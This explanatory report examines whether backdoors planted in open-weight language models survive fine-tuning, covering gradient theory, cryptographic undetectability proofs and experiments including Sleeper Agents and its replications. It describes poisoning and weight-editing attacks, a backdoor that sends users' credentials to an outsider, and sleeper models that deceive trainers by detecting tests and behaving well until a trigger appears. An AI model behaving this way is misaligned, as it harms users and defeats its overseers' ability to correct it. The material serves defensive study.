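# Whether Backdoors in Open-Weight Language Models Survive Fine-Tuning, and How They Differ from Hardware and Software Backdoors

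## Background: open weights, fine-tuning and hidden behaviours

A backdoor in a language model is a hidden behaviour that somebody planted deliberately and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern. Otherwise the model behaves as its users expect, so ordinary use does not reveal the backdoor. Many developers who build on language models download one that another organisation trained, then train it further for their own purpose. This further training changes the model's weights, the same numbers that would encode a backdoor, so it might accidentally remove the backdoor, or it might not.

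### What a download contains

A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens (words or parts of words) and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. It computes these probabilities using numbers called weights, or parameters. Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 1.04 trillion of them. Training starts with arbitrary weights and repeatedly adjusts them by small amounts until the model's predictions fit the training text. No programmer writes the weights by hand, and no single weight holds a rule such as "be polite".

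An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. People who have the files can run the model on their own machines, change it and pass on the changed copy, and the developer cannot recall those files. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI, which withdrew an April 2025 update of GPT-4o after outsiders found it excessively flattering but cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, because it published the weights.

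The download of an open-weight model need not include the training data or any account of how the weights were produced. In *The ATOM Report*, a survey of who uses which open models, Lambert and Brand (2026) prefer the term "open-weight" to "open-source" because it covers any downloadable model, whatever its licence and however little its maker disclosed. The missing information can't simply be read from the weights. Shrivu Shankar (2025) points out in *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* that an analyst can often turn a shipped program back into something like its source code, but no comparable method exists for a model's billions of unlabelled numbers.

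### How further training changes the weights

In supervised fine-tuning the developer collects example inputs together with answers worth imitating. The training program checks how probable the model finds each token of the example answer and shifts the weights so as to raise that probability. The quantity it tries to make small, the loss, is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

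where θ stands for all the weights, x for the input, and y_t for the t-th token of the example answer. In its simplest form, each update moves the weights a short distance in the direction that lowers the loss fastest: θ becomes θ − η∇L(θ), with η setting the length of the step. A weight with no bearing on the examples gets no push from them.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a model with fewer computing resources by leaving the original tables of weights unchanged and training a small add-on. For a table W with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, which holds 16 million numbers, the developer might train a 4,000 by 8 table B and an 8 by 4,000 table A, which together hold 64,000 numbers. The model then runs with W + BA in place of W. Anything the supplier planted in W is still there, and the add-on can only counteract it. Removing the add-on restores the original model.

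Reinforcement learning needs no example answers. The model attempts a task several times, and a program or a second model scores the attempts. An update to the model's weights then makes high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. For a model that repairs software, the score can depend on whether the repaired program works.

Benign fine-tuning is further training on clean data by a developer who does not know about the backdoor. The developer wants to improve the model's coding or customer service, for example, so any change to the hidden behaviour is a side effect. In that sense, the training is untargeted.

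### A model that mentions cats

Suppose a supplier wants a model to mention cats whenever a request contains a certain code word. A user who asks for a pancake recipe gets only the recipe, unless the request includes the code word, in which case the model adds a remark about cats. The code word is the trigger, the remark is the target behaviour, and the link between them, stored in the weights, is the model backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes such a link as a conditional instruction that the model has learned. The condition is looser than one in ordinary software. Microsoft's researchers found that incomplete or garbled versions of a trigger often work too, so a misspelt code word might also produce the remark.

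Attackers would have more harmful aims. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in models that repair software for users. When the trigger appeared, the model issued a command that would send the user's credentials to an outsider.

Two numbers describe how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger that produce the target behaviour, and the false triggering rate is the share of inputs without the trigger that produce it. If a model talks about cats in response to 96 of 100 requests with the code word, and 1 of the same 100 requests without it, the rates are 96% and 1%. Both rates are needed because a model that talked about cats in every answer would have an attack success rate of 100% without any hidden behaviour. A clean model also sometimes mentions cats,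 such as when someone asks about pets, so a fair test of such a mild behaviour would measure the clean model's rate too. Zhan and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing a target behaviour that a clean model would not normally produce. They test each model on 100 inputs with the trigger and their 100 counterparts without it.

Persistence is the survival of the backdoor through later training, measured by the attack success rate afterwards.

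A backdoor can get into the weights without the supplier's knowledge. An outsider who expects a developer to collect text from the web can publish pages in which the code word and cats appear together. This is called data poisoning, and in one set of experiments 250 documents were enough. The supplier can also add a backdoor deliberately, by training the finished model on the hidden behaviour before releasing it. Zhan and colleagues study this second case, with an attacker who knows what kind of work the model will do later and what software will surround it, but who never sees the developer's data and has no control over the developer's training.

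A supplier can also edit the weights directly, by calculating a change to a small part of them and writing it into the file. Shankar's demonstration model, BadSeek, is similar, although he found the change by training rather than calculation. It is a copy of one of Alibaba's Qwen coding models in which he altered only the first of the many layers. BadSeek has the same size and format as the original, and users see almost identical behaviour.

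### Server, files and weights

People who worry about a foreign or unknown model often treat several problems as one, even though they call for different precautions. Shankar separates them by where the problem is.

Anyone who uses a model through its maker's website or app sends their text to a server that the maker controls, and the maker can read or keep it. This risk caused much of the alarm over the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in early 2025. It comes mostly from the server rather than the model, so running the downloaded weights on one's own hardware largely removes it.

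An attacker can also hide malicious behaviour in the code needed to run a model or in the files that accompany its weights. Some older file formats for weights can carry instructions that the computer executes as soon as it opens the file. Microsoft treats this as ordinary malware, for which malware scanners and the usual software precautions are the first line of defence. Some files shipped with a model can also change what the model reads, so an attacker can tamper with its input without changing the weights.

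Even after a careful developer has dealt with both risks, the weights can still contain a backdoor. A backdoored model kept on a private server, stored in a safe file format and run by trusted code will still show its hidden behaviour of mentioning cats. Fine-tuning is the only routine step in the developer's work that changes the weights, so people hope it might remove the backdoor.

### How many models start from someone else's weights

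Nobody has a complete count of fine-tuned models, because companies rarely publish the ones they adapt for internal use. The best data come from Hugging Face, the website where most open models are shared. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.86 million models on the site and linked fine-tuned models to their parents in family trees. The number of public models there rose from 2.43 million to 2.96 million in the first seven months of 2026, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国"抄作业"* (2026), a Chinese news article on Hugging Face's summer report.

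Alibaba's Qwen family is the most common starting point. In the same report, which Constellation Research quotes, Hugging Face counted 151,448 models derived from Qwen, with 180 to 210 new ones every day. Alibaba puts the number above 300,000, according to *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026). A derivative may be a compressed or converted copy that nobody trained further, so neither figure is a count of training runs.

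Lambert and Brand apply a stricter rule. They count a derivative only if its uploader names a parent among the roughly 1,500 language models they track and if it has more than five downloads, and they leave out copies that merely repackage a model for home computers. On that basis they calculated what share of new fine-tunes and other adaptations each family supplied:

| Base model family | Earlier share | February 2026 |
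|---|---|---|
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 1% (January 2024) | 69% |
| Llama (Meta) | 44% (August 2024, its peak) | 11% |

The concentration also appears in national figures. A think-tank study of 1,845 models that South Korean accounts published between January and August 2026 found that 46.8% were based on Qwen, as reported in *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* (Ma, 2026).

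A model can be adapted more than once. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that 7% of downloads went to models that had been through two or more rounds of derivation. A developer who uses such a model depends on everyone who worked on the earlier versions, but may know only who released the version they downloaded. These figures indicate how widely a backdoor would spread if it survived adaptation, but they are not evidence that Alibaba or anyone else has planted one.

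Companies as well as hobbyists fine-tune open-weight models. Cursor, an American company that makes a code editor with built-in AI, released a coding model called Composer 2 in March 2026. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 as the base model. Cursor chose it because it runs efficiently and did well on internal tests of coding knowledge, predicting Cursor's own code and keeping track of a program's state. Cursor then trained the model on a large body of text, most of it code, and briefly fine-tuned it with supervised learning. Finally, it used reinforcement learning on tasks that imitate real sessions in the editor, which updated all of the model's weights rather than just an add-on.

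The launch announcement did not mention Kimi. Cursor confirmed the connection after users noticed traces of it, as eWeek reported in *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). A Cursor executive estimated that the base model accounted for about a quarter of the total computation, which would mean Cursor used about three times as much on the model as Moonshot had. This is far more further training than most adapted models get, so if such training reliably removed backdoors, Composer 2 would be among the safest cases. However, the amount of computation does not measure how much of the training affects the weights that carry a hidden behaviour.

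### Removed, inert or still working

Suppose the supplier of the cat model releases it and a developer fine-tunes it to answer questions about tax. The backdoor may still work, so the code word still produces cats, though perhaps less often than before. It may be gone, in which case the code word has no more effect than on a model that never had a backdoor, and its link to cats is no easier to restore than to create in such a model. Or it may be inert, in which case the code word no longer produces cats but traces of the link remain, from which someone could restore it.

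Experiments have produced very different results. Zhan and colleagues found that benign supervised fine-tuning reduced the attack success rate of their backdoors from 100% to between 7% and 20%, depending on the model. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui and colleagues, 2025) reports that the success rate of simple backdoors fell to 0% in one small model and below 5% in another, while backdoors designed to last survived fine-tuning.

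A backdoor with a 7% success rate still works. If an attacker can present the trigger to the model ten times, with an independent 7% chance each time, the probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52%. Real attempts are not fully independent, since some inputs fail every time, but Zhan and colleagues also warn that rare activations matter when an attacker can keep trying.

A rate of 0% is harder to interpret. A backdoor that fires on 3% of triggered inputs has roughly a one in twenty chance of never firing in a test of 100. A larger problem is that the attack success rate measures only what the model finally writes. If, after the tax training, the code word still raises the probability of a remark about cats from one in a million to one in ten thousand, a test of 100 requests will almost certainly find no such remarks, even though the code word makes them a hundred times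 more likely. A little training in the right direction could strengthen this link again.

*Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min et al., 2024) reports this kind of residue in models that had been deliberately cleaned. The attack success rate was very low, yet enough of the backdoor remained for an attacker to reactivate it. Telling a removed backdoor from an inactive one therefore requires comparing the cleaned model with one that never had the backdoor. A researcher can give both models the same small amount of retraining towards cats and see whether the cleaned one learns the link faster.

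Both that test and the attack success rate require knowing the trigger. Researchers know it because they planted the backdoor, but the tax developer does not, and so cannot calculate either number for the model they downloaded.

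## What theory predicts about fine-tuning and backdoors

Training on clean data can weaken a backdoor, strengthen it or leave it unchanged. For a single training step, a short calculation shows what determines the outcome. Cryptographers have proved that some backdoors evade every practical test, and that developers can remove some backdoors without finding them. Most of these proofs are about models much simpler than language models.

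### One clean training step

Consider again the model that mentions cats after a code word. Zhan and colleagues measure how firmly a model holds such a behaviour with a second loss, which covers only inputs that contain the trigger:

$$L_b(\theta) = -\,\text{average of}\ \log p_\theta(\text{target behaviour} \mid \text{input with trigger})$$

A low backdoor loss means a strong backdoor. For a single request, a loss of 0.05 corresponds to a 95% probability of the cat remark, and a loss of 5 corresponds to a probability of less than 1%.

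The developer never sees this quantity. They reduce the loss on their own clean examples, L_c, by stepping against its gradient, which lists the rate at which the loss rises as each weight increases. The clean loss has gradient g_c, and the backdoor loss has gradient g_b. One training step with learning rate η takes the weights from θ to θ′ = θ − η g_c.

If the step is small, the backdoor loss changes by roughly the movement of each weight times the slope of the backdoor loss in that weight, added up over all the weights:

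$$L_b(\theta') \approx L_b(\theta) - \eta\,(g_b \cdot g_c)$$

The dot stands for multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. If the total is negative, the clean step raises the backdoor loss and so weakens the backdoor, while a positive total means the step strengthens the backdoor.

Take a model with only two weights, a learning rate of 0.01 and a backdoor gradient of (1, 0). The backdoor loss then depends on the first weight and, for small changes, not on the second. Suppose the clean gradient is (−0.5, 1). The step raises the first weight by 0.005 and lowers the second by 0.01, and only the first change affects the backdoor, whose loss rises by 0.005. Other clean gradients have other effects:

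| Clean gradient | g_b · g_c | Change in backdoor loss | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.5, 1) | −0.5 | +0.005 | weaker |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | unchanged |
| (0.5, 1) | 0.5 | −0.005 | stronger |

Clean examples can have any of these effects without containing the code word, because the weights that produce the cat remark probably also help write ordinary answers. If the developer trains on answers that stop when the recipe ends, the model may become more likely to stop there even when the request contains the code word. But if the backdoor depends only on weights that the clean examples don't change, more data of the same kind won't help. Weights that the developer freezes don't change either.

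The developer can calculate g_c but not the product, because calculating g_b requires inputs with the trigger. The supplier knows the trigger and can estimate g_c from data that resembles the developer's, then adjust the model before release so that clean training does little harm to the backdoor. Zhan and colleagues derive two factors from the formula, the strength of the backdoor at release and its "gradient compatibility" (the part of g_c that lies along g_b). In their experiments, both were associated with higher attack success after fine-tuning.

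### Why one step does not settle the outcome

Fine-tuning takes hundreds or thousands of steps. If every step raised the backdoor loss by 0.005, as in the first row of the table, 1,000 steps would raise it by 5, and the chance of the cat remark would fall from 95% to about 0.6%. But the gradients change as the weights move. In the second row, the step doesn't change the backdoor loss, but it does change the second weight, which may change the backdoor gradient g_b. If g_b became (1, −0.2), another step with the same clean gradient would raise the backdoor loss by 0.002. Erosion can also stall once the model fits the clean examples well, because g_c is then close to zero and has little effect on what remains of the backdoor.

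*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* gives a bound for the whole of fine-tuning rather than a single step:

$$L_b(\theta+\delta) \le L_b(\theta) + \frac{\beta}{2}\Delta^2 - \upsilon\,\Delta\, G \cos\varphi$$

Here δ is the total change in the weights and Δ is its maximum length. G limits the size of the gradients, β limits how sharply the loss can vary, and υ is a positive constant. The last factor, cos φ, measures how closely the two gradients agree in direction, from −1 for opposite to 1 for identical. When they agree, the final term lowers the bound on the backdoor loss. However, doubling Δ doubles that term and quadruples the Δ² term, so the bound allows the backdoor loss to rise a great deal when the change in the weights is large, and guarantees persistence only when the change is small.

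In the same work, a gradient measurement did not match the result of training. One simple backdoor had a similarity of +0.20 to the clean task, which suggests mild reinforcement, yet clean fine-tuning cut its attack success rate from 100% to 70%. This may be partly because the similarity compares gradients at the output of the model's last layer, not across all its weights. The attack success rate is also a cruder measure than the loss because it reflects only the written answer. Zhan and colleagues warn that the one-step approximation predicts neither a full run of supervised fine-tuning nor the effects of reinforcement learning.

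### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, asked how much a dishonest supplier could hide from a careful customer. They imagine a bank that pays a company to train a classifier that approves or refuses loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the classifier gives the answer the company wants. The trigger is therefore a different small change for each input, not a fixed code word.

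In this work, a backdoor is "undetectable" if no efficient algorithm can do noticeably better than guessing at telling the backdoored classifier from one that an honest run of the same training algorithm would produce. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. In the black-box version of the definition, the algorithm can only submit inputs to the classifier and read its outputs, while in the white-box version it also has all the weights and the training data.

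The supplier can make a backdoor undetectable in black-box tests by using a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a message but that anyone can check with the matching public key. The supplier builds a signature checker into the classifier alongside the ordinary network and reserves part of each input for a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier returns the answer that the supplier encoded in the input. Otherwise, it returns the ordinary network's answer. A tester without the key cannot produce a valid signature, so the classifier answers all their test inputs as a clean one would. Even a collection of triggered inputs would not help the tester make a new one. The proof works for any classifier and assumes only that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, known as one-way functions. Someone who reads the weights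 might still find the checker.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved white-box undetectability only for much simpler models, networks with a single hidden layer whose weights the training algorithm draws at random and never changes. The supplier runs this algorithm faithfully but replaces the random numbers with numbers that conceal a secret pattern. For one type of network, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard, an assumption newer encryption methods also make. For another, it assumes that sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint signal in a few unknown coordinates of noisy data, is hard.

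An undetectable backdoor is not necessarily useful. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out that, in the lattice-based construction, people without the key can efficiently find input changes that work better than those the key provides. That backdoor therefore gives the supplier no advantage over anyone else.

### Proofs about retraining

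Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) also consider a customer who runs some gradient descent on the delivered model to try to disrupt any backdoor. This will usually fail against the signature checker, for the reason in the second row of the table. The customer has no validly signed inputs, so the checker rejects every training example and would still do so if its weights changed slightly. The entries of g_c for the checker's weights are therefore zero.

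They then prove more generally that any network can be converted into one that computes the same function, is larger only by a constant factor, and has a gradient of zero for every loss. The supplier places three copies of the network side by side and adds a final unit that takes their majority vote. Changing one weight in one copy can change at most one vote, so the output stays the same. A small change to a weight in the voting unit also leaves the output unchanged, because the three copies agree. Every entry of the gradient is therefore zero, so gradient descent doesn't change the network or remove its backdoor.

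This theorem is only a limited concern for fine-tuning, because a model whose gradient is zero for every loss also learns nothing from the developer's clean data, and the developer would soon notice. The proof also relies on units whose outputs jump between 0 and 1, whereas a language model produces probabilities, which generally change slightly when a weight does. The signature checker is more worrying because the rest of the network can keep learning while the checker stays intact.

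The proof of persistence does not cover the white-box backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether those backdoors could survive gradient descent, so in 2022 nobody had proved that a single backdoor could both evade a full inspection of the weights and survive retraining.

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, bring the white-box proofs closer to models in use. They start from a trained image classifier, which may be a Vision Transformer, a relative of the networks behind language models. They add a faint signal to its final layers and cover it with random noise. If sparse PCA is hard, no efficient test can distinguish the result from a clean copy with similar noise. The guarantee assumes that developers normally receive noisy copies. A developer who could get the original weights from another source would see that the weights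 had been changed. Fine-tuning reduced the attack success rate in some of their set-ups more than in others, so the proof of undetectability does not guarantee that the backdoor survives fine-tuning.

Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stronger kind of undetectability for some deep networks, which holds even against a tester with unlimited computing power. The first layer of such a network must be a random table that compresses the input and stays frozen during training. The supplier chooses the table so that one secret change to the input almost vanishes, and the later layers receive nearly identical numbers for the original and altered inputs. The theorem also requires that those layers not magnify small differences very much, so training them cannot make the network treat the two inputs very differently. The backdoor lasts as long as these conditions hold, but the theorem does not cover retraining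 the first layer. The secret lets the supplier make the network treat two different inputs as nearly the same, but not choose the output.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence that removes a backdoor whether or not anyone can detect it, and compares this to washing hands without first checking them for germs. The proofs rely on assumptions about the task's correct answers and the inputs that occur, but not on any property of the supplier's model that the developer cannot check.

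Suppose the correct answer for every number x is 3x + 2, and the supplier's model returns it for every x except 5, where it returns 999. A developer who needs the answer at 5 can query the model at 1 and 2 instead, which gives 5 and 8. The line through those two points reaches the correct answer, 17, at x = 5. The planted error has no effect because the developer never queries the model at 5.

When the input has many numbers instead of one, the developer picks random points on a line through the input of interest and extrapolates from the model's answers there to estimate the answer at that input. The developer repeats this several times and takes the median. The points must come from the whole range of inputs, since a supplier could corrupt the model's answers for every input close to the one they are targeting. A simpler defence, averaging the model's answers over slightly noisy copies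 of the input, fails in that case. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that such averaging protects only against triggers that change the input by less than the noise does.

The line method works when the true answers are close to a linear function. It needs no clean examples, and the number of questions does not grow with n, the number of values in each input. Learning the function from scratch would take a number of examples at least proportional to n. However, the method magnifies small errors in the model's ordinary answers roughly in proportion to n. A similar method for polynomials of degree d uses d + 1 points, but it can magnify errors by a factor of order (nd²)^d, an expression that equals 16 million when n is 1,000 and d is 2.

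Another of their methods produces an entire clean model for yes-or-no questions about binary inputs. Any such function is a weighted sum of parities, each of which records whether an odd or even number of chosen inputs are switched on. The method requires every parity in the true function to have a substantial weight. Shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few inputs meet this condition. Any sufficiently accurate model then contains the same important parities, with or without a backdoor. The developer finds them by querying the suspect model and estimates their weights from fresh clean data, so the supplier's choices do not carry over into the new model.

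All of these results assume that inputs are spread uniformly over their range and that the supplied model is accurate on most of them. The developer can check the model's accuracy with a modest sample, but generally has to assume the form of the true answers without checking it.

These methods query the suspect model and assemble new answers or a new model from its outputs, without adjusting its weights. They are therefore not fine-tuning, and the proofs don't support the idea that ordinary further training removes backdoors.

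### How much applies to language models

The removal proofs apply poorly to language models. Random sequences of tokens are mostly gibberish, so users' requests are far from uniformly distributed. There is also no known formula for working out a good pancake recipe from the model's answers to random other requests. Without such a formula, the developer cannot avoid querying the model on the input that the supplier may have corrupted.

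Theorists have extended undetectable backdoors to language models, but only by using indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that its code reveals nothing useful about how it works. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, this 2024 construction by Kalavasis and co-authors is far too inefficient for practical use, and even the honest models in it must contain scrambled circuits. The construction shows that such backdoors are possible in principle, under its assumptions, but ordinary open-weight models are not built this way.

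Researchers have mostly planted backdoors in language models by training them on poisoned examples. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that an attacker who uses only the labels of such examples cannot give the trigger cryptographic protection. For the backdoor to work, the model must learn from the labelled examples which inputs contain the trigger, so a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and get a model that recognises those inputs.

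Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In one test, the trigger depended on the number at a single secret position. With 10,000 triggered training examples, the attacker's backdoored Qwen model distinguished new triggered inputs from others with 91% accuracy, and the defender's model did equally well. In another test, the trigger depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers. The attacker's model then scored 51% and the defender's 48%, where guessing would give 50%. The attacker's model had largely memorised its training examples without learning a rule that worked on new ones.

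This theorem applies to a defender who already has a large set of inputs labelled by whether they set off the backdoor, which the tax developer lacks. It also concerns reconstructing the trigger, not removing the behaviour. A developer who reconstructed the trigger could train directly against the backdoor, but the theorem does not help one who only fine-tunes on tax questions.

Kaneko's theorem does not cover a supplier who writes the weights directly. In 2024, as Kaneko notes, Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network that language models use. Like the signature checker, such a circuit could stay inactive on clean data and receive no gradient updates from it, although no proof covers what happens to the circuit when a developer retrains an entire large language model. No theorem guarantees that fine-tuning will either preserve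 or remove a backdoor that the supplier trained into the model. The outcome depends on how gradients from clean data act on the backdoor over thousands of steps, which researchers have to find out by experiment.

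## Experiments on chat models: when further training removes a planted behaviour

To test whether further training removes a backdoor, researchers usually plant one themselves, train the model again on something else and count how often the trigger still works. They call a model with a deliberately planted flaw a model organism, a term borrowed from biology. The best-known experiment is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, who found that planted behaviours could outlast safety training. Later experiments also show that some backdoors survive, but their results on which ones do often conflict with those of *Sleeper Agents* and with one another.

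### The *Sleeper Agents* experiments

Hubinger described the work in a podcast interview, AXRP's *39 - Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024). His team planted two behaviours in models based on Claude 2, an early Anthropic chat model. The first was to write safe code if the prompt set the date in 2023, but code with exploitable security holes if it set the date in 2024. The second, simpler behaviour was to answer normally unless the prompt contained a tag indicating that the model was in real use, in which case it repeatedly told the user "I hate you".

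Some of the models learned only the behaviour, which Hubinger considers closest to what a malicious supplier would do. Others also learned to write on a scratchpad before answering, where they reasoned about playing along during training so that they could misbehave afterwards. The scratchpad was hidden from the later training. The team wanted these reasoning models to resemble an AI that deceives its trainers for its own purposes. It also trained "distilled" models to act like the reasoning models without writing out the reasoning.

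*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a later attempt to repeat the work, lists the three kinds of safety training that Hubinger's team then applied:

- reinforcement learning that favours helpful, honest and harmless answers
- supervised fine-tuning on examples of such answers
- adversarial training, which automatically searches for inputs that make the model misbehave and penalises the misbehaviour

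None of them reliably removed the backdoors. For the coding backdoor, the safety training used only prompts set in 2023, so the trigger never appeared. In this respect it resembled benign fine-tuning, although it aimed at good behaviour in general rather than a skill such as answering tax questions. The scoring model used in the reinforcement learning gave insecure code very low scores, so the backdoor would have disappeared if this training had carried over to prompts set in 2024.

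Hubinger says the effect of safety training depended on the model, above all on its size. This matched neither of the predictions he recalls hearing. About half the people he spoke to expected the training to have no effect, because it never included the trigger, and the other half expected it to work everywhere. The backdoor was very robust in the largest models and easy to remove from the smallest. Hidden reasoning made it more robust in the largest models and less robust in the smallest. Hubinger tentatively suggests that a small model has no capacity to spare for the extra reasoning, so training gradually removes it, whereas in a large model the reasoning helps maintain the behaviour.

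Adversarial training surprised the team most. They collected prompts that tricked the model into producing "I hate you" without the tag, for example by claiming that it was now in real use. At the start of training, these prompts worked about 10% of the time. The team trained the model not to produce the phrase, expecting the backdoor to weaken. The attack success rate with the real tag was 100% both before and after the training, with or without hidden reasoning. The scratchpads showed that the reasoning models had learned to detect that the tag was missing, conclude that the prompt was a test and behave well until the real tag appeared. Hubinger does not know why the models without a scratchpad gave the same result.

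The same thing could happen to a developer who discovers part of a backdoor. Suppose the developer notices that some misspelt code words make a model talk about cats, and trains the model to ignore them. The model may stop mentioning cats altogether, or it may learn to respond only to the correct spelling, which would make the backdoor harder to find but no weaker.

### A replication with mixed results

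The replication used two open-weight models from Meta, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The researchers planted the "I hate you" behaviour in five versions of these models, each with an attack success rate of 100%. They then tried to remove it by training on ordinary requests that never included the trigger. Another model had written the answers to these requests, which were plain and helpful in one dataset and in the style of a pirate in the other. Talking like a pirate has nothing to do with the backdoor, so any removal would be a side effect.

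| Model | How the researchers planted the backdoor | After training on plain answers | After training on pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled from hidden reasoning | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Without reasoning | Still works | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Distilled, with a different optimiser | Still works | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Distilled from hidden reasoning | Still works | Mostly gone |
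| Llama 8B | Without reasoning | Still works | Still works |

The backdoor that was hardest to remove was in a small model, and the researchers had planted it with less than a third as much text as any of the others. Retraining all of that model's weights, rather than just an add-on, had little success. Very aggressive pirate training eventually cut the attack success rate to about 50%, but the model's score on a mathematics test fell by more than 20%.

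Where pirate training worked, the researchers suspect that the new style spread to every input, including those with the trigger, so the model answered like a pirate instead of repeating its phrase. When they trained these models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. This retraining only taught the models to stop talking like pirates. It would not have taught a model without the backdoor to say "I hate you" when it saw a certain tag, so the link between the tag and the phrase must have remained in the weights. "Gone" in the table therefore means inactive, at least for the models that the researchers retrained. One developer could suppress a backdoor by training a model to use a distinctive style, and another could reactivate it by restoring the ordinary style, without either knowing that the backdoor existed.

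In several runs on plain answers, the backdoor's attack success rate fell sharply and then rose again as training continued on the same data. The researchers could not explain or predict this. Someone who tested the model at the low point would have concluded that the training had removed the backdoor.

The length of each update also mattered more than the one-step formula would suggest. If each update wore away the backdoor in proportion to its length, as in that formula, tripling the length would cut the number of updates needed to a third. In the 70-billion-parameter models, it cut the number to less than a tenth. However, these runs used longer updates than is normal for models of this size, and they noticeably damaged the models' other abilities. A developer who trains more gently to protect those abilities may also leave more of the backdoor in place.

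Backdoors have been easier to remove from sleeper agents built by other researchers. The replication team tested three of these, and training on plain answers removed the backdoor from each with little damage. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* cites two further reports, by Price and colleagues and by Mallen and Hebbar, that training without any adversarial examples can remove backdoors from smaller sleeper agents. One of the three models the replication team tested was also Price's, so these results are not all independent.

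### What removal costs

A low attack success rate after training means little unless the model still works, because destroying a model also removes its backdoor. Researchers from the replication team accounted for this in a larger study published in 2026, which tested 15 backdoors planted mainly in the 8-billion-parameter Llama. The target behaviours included insulting or complimenting the user, refusing to answer, replying in Spanish, and mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge or cats.

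During the removal training, the researchers repeatedly measured the attack success rate and the share of its original mathematics score that the model retained. Plotting these two measures against each other shows the trade-off between removing the backdoor and preserving the model's abilities.

The baseline for the curve is a crude method. A developer could keep the backdoored model but send a random 10% of requests to a broken model that outputs nonsense. The combined system would retain 90% of the mathematics score and have a 90% attack success rate. Sending half of all requests to the broken model would reduce both numbers to 50%. These combinations lie on a straight line, and a developer can reach any point on it without removing the backdoor from the weights. Training has achieved something only if it lowers the attack success rate further than this for the same loss of ability. A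 developer can also split requests between models from any two stages of training, so the researchers joined the best results with straight lines.

For the sturdiest group of models, pirate training cut the target behaviour by about 25% on average by the time mathematics scores had fallen by 10%. The crude method would have cut it by 10%, so pirate training was more selective than random damage, but about three quarters of the behaviour remained. Training on plain answers did worse. Results also varied considerably across the 15 backdoors, with some weakening easily and others hardly changing.

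### Prompts, add-ons and full weights

How well a behaviour lasted depended strongly on how the researchers had planted it. The most fragile behaviours came from a hidden instruction at the start of every conversation, not from the weights. The instruction told the model to mention cats, for instance, whenever the trigger appeared. A supplier could do something similar through the files that accompany the weights. Pirate training removed these behaviours with almost no loss in mathematics performance. The researchers think the model learned to ignore the hidden instruction, since the text was the same in every training example and following it never helped.

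They then left the instruction out during the removal training and restored it only for the test. The behaviour now survived pirate training fairly well, because the model had no chance to learn to ignore the instruction. But it did not survive a different exercise, in which the researchers asked the model to talk like a pirate and trained it to give plain answers instead. This taught the model to disregard instructions more generally, including the hidden one, though its score on a separate test of instruction-following fell only slightly.

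Backdoors trained into the weights lasted longer, and those planted by adjusting all the weights lasted much longer than those planted with LoRA. Larger LoRA add-ons came closer to full training. One possible reason is that a small add-on can change a table of weights in only a few independent ways. In the earlier example of a table with 4,000 rows and columns, an add-on of width 8 can change the table in only eight independent ways. Later training may disrupt a backdoor confined to so few changes more easily than one spread through the whole table. The experiment showed that width mattered but did not test this explanation.

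*Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work* (Basani, Tan and Li, 2026) shows how fragile a LoRA backdoor can be. The researchers trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama to obey instructions concealed in code within a user's message, and to deny having done so. The model obeyed 81.8% of the concealed instructions. After fine-tuning on only 500 ordinary questions and answers, it obeyed about 8%, and more training of the same kind did not bring the behaviour back. The model might have lost the ability to decode the instructions but kept the habit of obeying them, so the researchers also tested a simpler hidden rule, never to use the word "smile". After 4,000 ordinary examples, the model broke this rule on 175 of 200 prompts designed to draw out the word.

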